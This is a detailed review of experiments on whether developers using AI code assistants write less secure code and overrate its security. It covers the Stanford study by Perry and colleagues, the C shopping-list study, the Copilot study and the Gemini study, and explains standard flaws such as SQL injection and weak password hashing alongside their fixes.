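# Developers' overconfidence in AI-written code and their acceptance of its security flaws

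## How insecure code gets accepted, and how this is measured

AI code assistants suggest code to developers, either as completions while they type or as answers in a chat window. Newer coding agents edit files and run commands with little direction, then hand over a whole change at once. Someone still has to decide what to keep, and that decision affects security because the proposed code may contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what it should not. Much of the research builds on *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford experiment in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and rated it as more secure. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model, and most later experiments also tested models well behind those of late 2026.

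Accepting a completion takes one keystroke. For the experiment in *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) built an assistant modelled on GitHub Copilot. When the developer stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the tool sent the preceding code to a model (OpenAI's code-cushman-001) and showed the model's continuation in grey. Pressing the space bar inserted the suggestion into the file, and continuing to type rejected it. In a chat, developers usually accept code by copying it from the answer, and Perry and colleagues counted each such copy. They acknowledge that this count misses code that influenced what a participant then typed by hand.

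Developers can also edit code they have accepted without fixing the flaw, for example by renaming two variables in an insecure function. Acceptance therefore covers any decision to keep suggested code, edited or not.

### Two flaws that pass an ordinary test

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. A developer can build the query by joining pieces of text:

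```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

or can write a parameterised query, which hands the command and the name to the database separately, with a question mark holding the name's place:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

A tester who types Alice gets Alice's orders from both versions. If a visitor instead types `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early in the first version, and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for orders where the customer is x *or* where a equals a, which is always true, so the visitor gets everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. The second version uses a parameterised query, so the database looks for a customer whose name is the whole string and finds nobody. OWASP, a non-profit that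 publishes security guidance, recommends parameterised queries for this reason in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*.

SQL injection is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-89* notes that a query built by joining input into the SQL text behaves properly only if the input contains no single quotation mark. A customer name such as O'Reilly breaks the query, so an ordinary test could expose the flaw if the tester happened to use that name instead of Alice.

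The other recurring flaw concerns passwords. A careful website keeps no passwords, only hashes of them. A hash is a string computed from the password that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password except by guessing. At login the site hashes whatever the user typed and compares. Here is the job done with MD5, an old and very fast hash function, and then with bcrypt, a slow one meant for passwords:

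```python
# MD5
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
ok = hashlib.md5(attempt.encode()).hexdigest() == stored

# bcrypt
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
ok = bcrypt.checkpw(attempt.encode(), stored)
```

Both versions pass the obvious test, which is to register, log in with the right password and then try a wrong one. The difference appears only after someone steals the table of hashes (perhaps by SQL injection, as MITRE's *CWE-916* notes). The thief then guesses passwords, hashes each guess and looks for a match. A million guesses take a second if each hash takes a microsecond, but almost three days if each takes a quarter of a second.

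The bcrypt version also adds a salt, a random value that is hashed along with the password. Two users who both chose "sunshine" therefore have different hashes, and the thief has to attack each account separately instead of using a precomputed table. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires a salt and a suitable password hashing scheme, and recommends making each hash take as much computation as the server can comfortably handle.

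A partial fix is easy to mistake for a complete one. The "good" code in MITRE's own entry adds a salt but still uses MD5, with a note underneath that MD5 is no longer secure. Public repositories also still contain plenty of MD5 code, which is why, according to Sandoval and colleagues, language models learned to suggest it for passwords.

Researchers used password storage as a test task before AI assistants were common. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues watched 20 computer science students attempt it for *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). Yardim, Serafini and colleagues adapted the same task for *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026). They gave it to 21 students, whom they observed in 2023, and 80 freelance developers, and everyone in both groups could use AI. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gave a password storage task to 76 freelancers for *Exploring the Impact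 of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (2025), with most of them working with a manipulated ChatGPT.

Participants' logs also show that working code can be insecure. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, one participant asked the assistant for a function that signs a message. The code it returned was insecure and also failed to run because a line that loads a library was missing. The participant used the error message to work out the missing line, wrote tests that passed and submitted the code. The security flaw produced no error message, and the tests checked functional correctness, which is whether code does what the developer wanted on ordinary inputs.

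### From suggestion to accepted flaw

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough or comparing it with other evidence. Overconfidence here means rating one's code as more secure than it is. The two often occur together, but they are different failures. Participants in a study by Yardim and colleagues voiced doubts about AI answers on security and still frequently pasted the code, which looks more like automation bias than overconfidence.

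Whatever the cause, the number of flaws that get in through suggestions is a product of three terms:

accepted flaws = suggestions × share flawed × share of flawed ones accepted

The numbers in the table are invented. In one row, a developer sees 100 suggestions, 20 of them flawed, and catches half of the flawed ones, so ten flaws get into the code. The other rows change one or two terms at a time.

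| Invented case | Suggestions | Share flawed | Share of flawed ones accepted | Flaws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Better model | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Better checking | 100 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Better model, laxer checking | 100 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Better model, three times the code | 300 | 10% | 50% | 15 |

A better model reduces the share of code that is flawed, and better checking reduces the share of flawed code that developers accept. Halving either share has the same effect on the total number of flaws accepted, if nothing else changes. But a change in the model can also change how developers behave. A developer who rarely encounters flaws may stop looking for them, and a developer with a better tool will probably use more of its code. A better model can therefore leave the finished program almost no more secure, or even less secure.

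Real counts for the chain are rare, but Sandoval and colleagues have them for one flaw because their tool logged its suggestions. Their participants, mostly students, were writing a shopping list program in C. The flaw was storing a pointer to an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which leaves the pointer invalid if another part of the program frees that memory. Across the 24 participants listed as having this flaw in their finished files, the assistant suggested it 230 times and they accepted it 53 times. That would make the last term of the chain about 23 per cent.

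That percentage is inflated because the 24 participants exclude anyone who rejected every flawed suggestion and finished with clean code. Rejection is also weak evidence that a participant noticed a flaw. One participant received the flawed suggestion 69 times and accepted it five times, but is unlikely to have noticed the flaw in all 64 other cases. The finished files also contained 53 instances of flawed code, but the match with the number of accepted suggestions is a coincidence. One participant accepted ten flawed suggestions and ended with five instances, while another received none and wrote three instances unaided.

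### Scoring the code, and the developer's opinion of it

Counting the flaws in code takes a lot of work. Sandoval and colleagues first considered automatic tools, but static scanners, which search source code for known bad patterns, raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws. Fuzzers, which feed random inputs to a running program, stop at the first crash and so never reach the flaws behind it. Three of the researchers instead read the code together, without knowing which group had written it, and matched each flaw to a CWE entry. This took 66 person-hours for 58 submissions and a handful of programs that the model had written alone.

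Perry and colleagues had two raters sort each answer into classes such as secure, partially secure and insecure. They measured agreement between the raters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For security, kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 depending on the task, which is good, though the raters still disagreed on some answers. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had developers build one small web application and scored it from 0 to 5 on five kinds of flaw, including SQL injection and weak password storage. Two people reviewed every submission, and the scanners Bandit and SonarQube served as a cross-check.

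These scores can't be converted into one another, and the choice of score can change which group appears to write more secure code. In the shopping list experiment, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code than the unassisted group but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09, among functions that compiled), because it wrote longer programs.

Data on perceived security is much easier to collect. For each task, Perry and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely." Comparing their answers with the raters' verdicts shows whether people who wrote insecure code thought it was secure. It doesn't show exactly how confident they were, because agreeing with the statement doesn't give a probability of being right, such as 70%. Researchers need such a number to check calibration, the match between stated confidence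 and the share of judgements that prove right.

### Comparing groups

An insecure program written with an assistant is weak evidence that the assistant caused the flaws, since the same person might have written an insecure program without it. Experimenters therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which does the same tasks without the assistant. Random assignment spreads skill, experience and carelessness evenly on average, but small groups can still end up uneven. Perry and colleagues had 33 people with the assistant and 14 without.

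Control groups have also become harder to keep. When Jost and colleagues piloted their study, one freelancer quit after learning that the assignment meant working without AI. The researchers then hid the comparison from everyone else. Seven people in the control group used AI tools against instructions, and the researchers had to drop them.

Researchers usually check whether a difference could be due to chance by calculating a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In small groups, the p-value can depend on very few people, as it does for the SQL task in the Stanford experiment. With the assistant, 36 per cent of participants (12 of 33) wrote code open to injection. For the control group, the paper's text gives 7 per cent, which is one person,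 and a p-value of 0.041. However, the paper's table of answers gives 21 per cent, which is three people. With three, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is not significant.

The odds ratio shifts just as much. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. With the assistant, the odds of an injectable answer were 12 to 21, or 0.57. In the control group they were 3 to 11, or 0.27, going by the table. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.1, where 1 would mean no difference. With the text's count of one person in the control group instead of three, it would be 7.4. Perry and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios while adjusting for other factors, here security classes, student status and years of programming. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, and the one for this task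 converts to an odds ratio of 2.4, with a p-value of 0.28. That is much closer to the table's 2.1 than to the text's 7.4, so the table is probably right.

A large p-value means that a study didn't find clear evidence of a difference between two groups, not that the groups are the same. To argue that an assistant does no harm, researchers need a non-inferiority test, which drug trials use for side effects. They assume that the assisted group is worse by more than a tolerable margin, then look for evidence against that assumption. Security researchers haven't agreed on a margin. Sandoval and colleagues followed medical practice in setting theirs at 10 per cent more flaws, and published their data so that others could try a stricter one.

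## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

Perry and colleagues first released their paper in November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so most of their participants had probably had little practice with AI assistants. The final version appeared at CCS 2023, a leading computer security conference. Everyone in the experiment could search the web, and one group could also use an AI assistant. The control group therefore worked roughly as programmers did before assistants existed, with documentation and other people's code available online.

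### Who took part

The researchers recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth at two large American universities and four companies. Each received a $30 gift card for up to two hours' work. Recruits needed no knowledge of security, but they had to show they could read a simple loop. Some failed that check or quit, which left 31 undergraduates, 9 graduate students and 7 professionals.

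The researchers gave the assistant to about two-thirds of the participants because they wanted to see how people used it. Almost the same share of each group had taken a security class (10 of 33 with the assistant, 4 of 14 without), but the control group had more programming experience. Going by the paper's list of participants, its median was six years, compared with four for assistant users, which may explain part of the difference in their code. However, six of the seven professionals had the assistant.

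Participants worked in a purpose-built program that recorded everything they typed. Those with the assistant had a second panel where they could write any prompt, adjust two of the model's settings and copy the result into their code. The instructions told both groups that they would "solve a series of security-related programming problems". This probably made people more careful than they would be at work, but their code still had security flaws.

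### Five tasks

Each participant got six tasks in random order. The researchers dropped one, which asked for a function to display a user's input in a browser, because it was so vague that many people simply opened a pop-up box. Converting the published percentages for the other five back into people gives these counts:

| Task | Secure, with assistant (of 33) | Secure, without (of 14) | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
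|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Signing (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted directory (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| SQL (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) |
| Number formatting (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) |

The remaining answers were either partly secure or impossible to score, often because the code didn't run or the participant left the task blank.

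The encryption task has the clearest result. Participants had to write one function to encrypt a text with a given key and another to decrypt it. About half of the assistant users wrote insecure code, compared with two people in the control group (p = 0.017). Many of the insecure answers used trivial ciphers. In one example from a lecture on the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the assistant's code combined each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key as needed. The code decrypts correctly, so it passes any ordinary test, but anyone who can guess a stretch of the message as long as the key can recover the key and read the rest.

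Other encryption answers had subtler flaws. One participant had programmed for 48 years, held a doctorate and had taken a class in computer security. The assistant gave him code that used AES, a strong modern cipher, in a mode that also produces an authentication tag. The tag is a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering, but the code returned the encrypted text without it. He took this to mean that the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code.

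The signing task required participants to sign a message with ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key and forge further signatures. More than 60 per cent of assistant users chose a library with unsafe randomness, despite a security warning in its documentation. The few secure answers either derived the number from the key and the message, which removes the need for randomness, or used a library that the assistant was unlikely to suggest.

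Only one assistant user and three control participants signed the message securely. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, using a chi-squared test. That test relies on an approximation that is poor when counts are this small. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives about 0.07.

On the directory task, four people in each group wrote a fully secure answer, which was 12 per cent of those with the AI assistant and 29 per cent of those without it. That difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17). However, assistant users were significantly more likely to fail to handle symbolic links, which are directory entries that lead to a file somewhere else (p = 0.019).

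### How one flaw got in

The directory task asked for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory named `/safedir`. One participant, a graduate student with twelve years of programming and no security class, began by asking the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns the file. The result worked. The participant then added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir` and asked again. The new function returned nothing if the path did not start with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. In outline, such a function looks like this:

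```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

A quick test would support it, since `/safedir/notes.txt` opens and `/etc/passwd` doesn't. But two dots in a path mean "go up one directory". The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` starts with the right letters and leads straight out of the directory to the file that the function should protect. A symbolic link inside `/safedir` can do the same. A safer function first works out where the path really leads and then checks the result:

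```python
def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        return None
    return open(real)
```

This participant had noticed the security requirement and put it in the prompt. For ordinary paths, the assistant's code met the requirement as worded. To reject it, the participant would have needed to think of an unusual path or already know the trick. According to Perry and colleagues, the people who got this right mostly knew it beforehand or found it while searching the web, and assistant users may have searched less. The lecture makes the same point about libraries, since control participants visited the documentation while assistant users relied on the assistant.

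### SQL, C and code that doesn't work

On the SQL task, participants had to add a student's name and age to a database. One participant's first prompt did not mention SQL and produced nothing useful. The second mentioned SQL, and the assistant returned a query built by string concatenation, which the participant copied.

The paper by Perry and colleagues gives conflicting control-group figures for this task, 7 per cent in the text and 21 per cent in the table. In an earlier version, the table has one control participant with injectable code and nine with secure code, while the final table has three and seven. The researchers seem to have reclassified two answers and left the old figure and its p-value in the text.

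On the C task, however, overall security hardly differed between the two groups. Participants had to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000", and the assistant kept producing JavaScript or Go. One person sent it 21 prompts and changed a setting six times to try to get C. Only five assistant users and three control participants wrote fully correct code. Some people solved an easier problem, for instance by leaving out the commas, which also gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake. Sandoval and colleagues, whose only task was in C, didn't find a clear difference in security either.

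Integer overflow was the one mistake that assistant users made significantly more often in C. The assistant tended to handle negative numbers by flipping their sign. A standard C integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, so flipping its sign typically gives the same negative number back.

Two of the researchers watched the recordings and labeled the source of each mistake. Of the 12 assistant users whose SQL was open to injection, 10 introduced the flaw with the assistant's involvement and 2 without it. For missed symbolic links, the numbers were 24 and 5. These labels show how a flaw entered the code, but only a comparison with the control group can show how many flaws the assistant added.

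That comparison is harder because so much of the code did not work. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, argue that code should pass functional tests before anyone scores its security, because otherwise ordinary bugs distort the result. Applying their rule to the Stanford counts makes little difference to the direction of the findings. Among fully working answers, 12 of 22 from assistant users had insecure encryption, against 1 of 11 from the control group. For the directory task, 10 of 15 were insecure, against 1 of 5, and for SQL, 9 of 17 against 3 of 9. For signing, 17 of 18 fell short of fully secure, against 6 of 9. However, the assistant also affects who ends up with working code, so applying the rule means the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned.

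### Confidence and trust

On all five tasks, assistant users on average agreed more strongly than control participants that they had solved the task securely, but on four of the five, a smaller share of their answers was fully secure. The experiment became well known for this combination of results. According to the lecture, the gap in confidence was clearest among people with insecure answers and weaker among those with secure ones.

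The confidence averages warrant some caution because Perry and colleagues report no significance test for them. In one example they detail, assistant users with insecure encryption rated their security at 3.5, while control participants with insecure encryption rated theirs at 2.0, where a higher number means stronger agreement. The final table lists only two such control participants, so the 2.0 appears to be the average of two ratings. It is encouraging that the averages differ in the same direction on all five tasks, but the same 47 people answered all of them, and a handful of confident people in one group could tilt every average.

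It is also unclear whether the assistant made people more confident about security in particular. Among participants with incorrect answers, assistant users also rated their answers as more correct than the control group did on every task except the directory one. Perhaps code that arrives quickly and looks finished raises confidence in general, though people can also be overconfident about code they wrote entirely by themselves. Participants gave other reasons in their comments. One was weak in JavaScript and "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another trusted the assistant because its code used library functions, although that doesn't make code secure when the library itself is the problem.

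Assistant users also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. Those with insecure answers reported more trust on every task. Their ratings averaged 4.0 on the directory task, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, and 3.53 on the signing task, compared with 1.0. According to the table, the 1.5 is an average from four people and the 1.0 is one person's rating.

The experiment cannot show whether trusting the AI leads people to accept bad code, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, not trust in it. Someone who knows about symbolic links will probably write a secure function and also distrust an assistant whose code doesn't handle them, so that knowledge would explain both the security and the low trust. Participants also answered the question about trust after finishing the task, and someone who had just noticed a mistake in the assistant's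 output would naturally report less trust.

### Copying, editing and prompting

People without security experience copied more of the assistant's output on two of the tasks. They copied 22 per cent of outputs for encryption and 25 per cent for SQL, while people with security experience copied 9 and 7 per cent. The rates were nearly equal for signing (15 and 17 per cent) and for the directory task (5 per cent each), and nobody copied any of the C code. A low rate can mean suspicion or many attempts, since somebody who asks ten times and copies only the last answer has a rate of 10 per cent.

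Perry and colleagues also compared each submitted answer with the most similar output the assistant had given that participant, to detect influence beyond direct copying. They measured the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. They report that 87 per cent of secure answers "required significant edits from users", which would be 27 of the 31 fully secure answers the table shows for assistant users.

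"Required" is too strong, because the result doesn't show that a typical user would get safer code by editing more. Edit distance measures how different two pieces of code look, so an answer written from scratch after ignoring the assistant also has a large edit distance. Seven of the 31 secure answers were in C, where nobody copied anything from the assistant. Even where people did edit, the ones who knew what to change probably knew more about security to begin with.

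Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task. Nearly everyone tried describing the task in plain words, and most fed the assistant's earlier output back to it at some point. One person repeatedly pasted each answer in as the next prompt and kept the library that the assistant had picked at the start. People accepted more of the results when their prompts were long (43 per cent, against 16 per cent for short ones) or already contained code. But prompts built from the assistant's own output were much less common among prompts that led to secure answers than among accepted prompts in general, perhaps because a flaw in one answer is likely to carry over to the next.

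Only 1 per cent of prompts to the assistant contained words about security or safety. They came from two people, whom the paper's table lists as 4.3 per cent of users. That percentage is based on all 47 participants, but only 33 had the assistant, so the correct share would be 6 per cent. One of the two wrote "make this more secure" above a piece of C code.

One of the adjustable settings was temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each next word or symbol. At zero, the default, the model picks the likeliest continuation every time, so repeating a prompt gives much the same code. Sixteen of the 33 assistant users never changed it. People who did change it had fewer insecure answers on four tasks:

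| Task | Insecure, temperature changed | Insecure, temperature not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 20% | 70% |
| Restricted directory | 50% | 81% |
| SQL | 20% | 47% |
| Number formatting in C | 25% | 39% |

A higher temperature might help directly by showing people several versions to choose from, and because so much public code is insecure, the most likely code is not always the safest. But people who adjust the temperature may also be more comfortable with programming tools and more willing to keep working on an answer. Perry and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their experiment could not separate them because it did not assign temperatures at random.

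### Testing the statistics

The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one gives a small p-value by chance. If the assistant had no effect on any task, a single test would have a 5 per cent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, and five independent tests would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A correction for multiple comparisons compensates by requiring smaller p-values when there are more tests.

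Perry and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to their regressions, which adjust for participants' backgrounds. The method sorts the five p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold. The smallest must be at most 0.01 (one fifth of 0.05), the next 0.02, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the significant results should be false positives.

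The odds ratios here compare the odds of a secure answer with and without the assistant, so a number below 1 means that assistant users did worse:

| Task | Odds ratio | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Number formatting in C | 2.64 | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| SQL | 0.41 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Restricted directory | 0.58 | 0.562 | 0.05 |

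No task passes. Encryption comes closest and is still the most convincing single result, because the difference also appears in the simple counts and among working answers. The signing regression is barely usable. It includes only four secure answers, and its standard error for student status is about 40 million because the data are too sparse to produce a stable estimate.

Five small tests might all miss an effect that one larger test would find. The researchers also ran a regression on all the answers together, which gives a coefficient of −0.6315 for having the assistant, with a standard error of 0.331 and a p-value of 0.056. Converted to an odds ratio, that is:

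odds ratio = e^(−0.6315) ≈ 0.53

95% interval = e^(−0.6315 ± 1.96 × 0.331) ≈ 0.28 to 1.02

The raw counts give almost the same ratio as the regression, which treats some partly secure answers as secure. With the answers sorted that way and those the raters could not judge left out, the control group had 29 secure and 29 insecure answers, and the assistant users had 46 and 88. So 50 per cent of the control group's answers were secure, compared with 34 per cent of the assistant users'. The odds of a secure answer were 1 for the control group and 0.52 for the assistant users, which gives a ratio of 0.52.

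In the final abstract, Perry and colleagues write that participants with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The pooled regression does not quite support "significantly", because its p-value of 0.056 is above 0.05 and its confidence interval includes 1. The abstract of a 2023 workshop version has only "less secure code", which fits the evidence better.

The best estimate is that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, and most of the interval lies well below 1, so narrowly missing the cut-off doesn't show that the assistant was harmless. But the interval probably understates the uncertainty. The reported standard error of 0.331 is very close to the 0.32 or so expected if all 192 scored answers came from different people. They came from 47 people who each attempted several tasks, and someone who is careless on one task is likely to be careless on the next.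 Accounting for this would normally widen the interval further past 1. The experiment mainly needed more people, as splitting the participants evenly would have shrunk the standard errors by only about 9 per cent.

### The experiment's limits

Perry and colleagues point out that university students are not the people most likely to use these assistants every day. Professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code, and their tools may be better suited to their company's code. Participants also had a time limit, and their results did not affect their jobs. The program's layout and the wait for each answer may have influenced how people used the assistant. The researchers add that they would need a larger sample to study subtler effects, such as the effect of native language. In the lecture, they report that assistant users who were not native English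 speakers wrote secure code slightly less often, with no such pattern in the control group.

Srivastava did not regard the results as a complete condemnation of AI coding tools, according to SoS-VO, an online hub for security research, which summarised her comments to the news site TechCrunch in *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*. She said the participants had lacked the security skills to spot the flaws, and she considered the tools dependable for low-risk work such as exploratory research code.

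The assistant is the most dated part of the experiment. It often failed to write in the right programming language, which no current assistant would do, and the rates at which it produced each flaw are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The tasks are less dated. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) reused the directory task and the scoring criteria for *HILDE*, a study of a new kind of code assistant. They chose prompts likely to bring out vulnerabilities, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much newer model, could still produce code that let a path lead outside `/safedir`.

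## Later experiments with and without an assistant

Other experiments with control groups have mostly found no clear difference in code security between people who had an assistant and people who didn't. Either assistants do little harm on the tasks tested, or the experiments were too small or too coarse to detect the harm. The better explanation varies by experiment.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues released their paper in August 2022, three months before the Stanford paper. Their 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program. Half of the students had the assistant, and all of them could search the web. The assignment was deliberately tricky. For example, one function had to write an item's description into a block of memory whose maximum size appeared only in a line near the top of the file. A student who overlooked that line could write a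 function that passed the basic tests but wrote past the end of the block when an item had a long name.

To check for serious harm, the researchers used a non-inferiority test with their 10 per cent margin. Suppose the control group has 50 severe flaws per 1,000 lines. The assisted group then passes only if the data are strong evidence that its rate is below 55. These invented results show how the test can disagree with an ordinary one:

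| Invented case | Estimate with assistant | Range that fits the data | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample, no visible harm | 48 | 43 to 53 | No difference found | Passes |
| Small sample, no visible harm | 48 | 38 to 58 | No difference found | Fails |
| Huge sample, slight harm | 53 | 52 to 54 | Clearly worse | Passes |

The small sample fails because its data are still consistent with a rate above 55. The huge sample passes because the harm from the assistant, though clear, is smaller than the margin.

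For severe flaws per line, the real assisted group passed among functions that compiled (p = 0.04). It narrowly failed among functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), even though its average for those functions was 22 per cent lower than the control group's. That estimate was less certain because only 208 functions passed the basic tests, compared with 343 that compiled.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude in their abstract that using language models "does not introduce new security risks". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the assistant probably raised the rate of severe flaws per line by less than 10 per cent in this assignment.

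Adding up the average number of severe flaws in each of the 11 functions gives about 20 for a complete program in both groups. The assisted group's compiling functions contained more severe flaws in total (451 against 290), but that group had also finished more functions (204 against 139), and the control group would have added more flaws by writing the functions it was missing.

Among individual functions, the one for removing duplicate items had fewer severe flaws with the assistant (an average of 0.93, against 1.67 without it), while the one for updating an item had more (3.67 against 2.71). Sandoval and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant, but with so many functions to compare, a few such results could occur by chance.

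In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the experiment and gives the high error rate, twenty severe flaws in a shopping-list program, as a reason for caution. Nearly everyone makes mistakes in C, and so many mistakes can hide a difference caused by the assistant. Sandoval also stresses that code no worse than the control group's can still be unsafe, and that the result could reverse for the server side of a web application, where injection and login flaws are the most common.

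### Who wrote the flaws

The assistant logged its suggestions, so Sandoval and colleagues could check which code in the finished files came from it. They counted a passage as coming from a suggestion if it matched exactly or if the participant had changed no more than about half of it. Of the 564 flaws in the assisted group's code, participants had typed 63 per cent themselves. Accepted suggestions accounted for 36 per cent, 16 per cent word for word and 20 per cent after edits.

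People typed 60 per cent of the code and suggestions supplied 34 per cent. Each source had about as many flaws as its share of the code would predict, so the flaw counts don't show that people wrote worse code than the model. The researchers also checked five programs that code-cushman-001 had written alone. These averaged 2.02 severe flaws per function that compiled, close to the averages for both groups of students.

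Flaws are also harder to attribute to either the person or the model than the percentages suggest. For the copied-pointer flaw, 17 of the 24 affected participants first saw it in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it first, and the assistant then suggested it to five of them, because a model that continues existing code tends to repeat the mistakes in it. A flaw counts as human-written even if the participant learned it from an earlier suggestion and then typed it by hand.

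### Copilot on an easier and a harder task

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) recruited 25 people, mostly graduate students. Each wrote two programs in C, one with GitHub Copilot, which at the time ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex, and one without it. Most were using Copilot for the first time. Participants had an hour per task and knew that their code had to be secure.

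The easier task was a function for signing in to an application. The harder one had to carry out a series of transactions listed in a file and then rename the file. Two people checked each working answer for 11 kinds of flaw on the easier task and 12 on the harder one. Converting the published scores back into flaws gives these averages:

| Task | Working answers, with / without Copilot | Average flaws with Copilot | Average flaws without | p-value |
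|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 10 / 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| Transactions | 10 / 8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 0.36 |

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot was associated with more secure code on the harder task and had no effect on the easier one, though they acknowledge that neither difference was statistically significant. For the harder task, the standard deviations they report imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.4 more flaws with Copilot to 3 fewer, so the data are consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. All but one person in each group left the transaction code open to SQL injection (9 of 10 with Copilot and 7 of 8 without it).

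They also report that, of the 17 people with two working programs, 8 did better with Copilot and 9 without. But everyone used Copilot on only one task, and 15 of the 17 scored higher on the sign-in task, so the comparison mostly reflects who had Copilot for the easier program and is almost no evidence of Copilot's effect.

They suggest that Copilot may help because people under pressure stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while Copilot's suggestions stay as good as before. Participants edited fewer of the suggestions they accepted on the harder task (17 per cent, against 22 per cent on the easier one). If they are right, Copilot could have the opposite effect on someone who never stops caring about security. The experiment was too small to test either possibility.

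### Gemini and a web application

Jost and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 159 freelancers in three groups of 53. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, one used the paid version, and one worked without AI. Each participant completed a Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers instructed everyone to pay attention to security.

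The researchers scored only the 138 working applications. Each could earn one point for avoiding each of five kinds of flaw: weak password storage, SQL injection, poor input validation, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, a site displays an attacker's text in a way that lets the text run as code in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, for example to delete a saved link.

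| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working applications | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Mean score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference in the overall score, but the result for paid Gemini was close to significant. In a regression that adjusts for experience and other factors, paid Gemini raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 54 per cent compared with no AI (p = 0.025). After a correction for comparing three groups, the p-value rose to 0.065. They also estimate the gain from paid Gemini at 10 percentage points, with an interval from 5.8 to 14.9. That interval must be too narrow, because an interval that far from zero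 would correspond to a much smaller p-value.

Password storage was clearly more secure with Gemini, which the average also doesn't show. The published percentages correspond to 19 insecure applications out of 47 without AI and 17 out of 91 with Gemini. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.008, which stays below 0.05 when multiplied by five to account for the five kinds of flaw. Some participants said Gemini had helped them choose a hashing method, though one said its first answers stored passwords as plain text.

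Nearly every application was vulnerable to request forgery, and using Gemini made almost no difference. Only four participants mentioned taking measures against it, while 19 mentioned preventing SQL injection.

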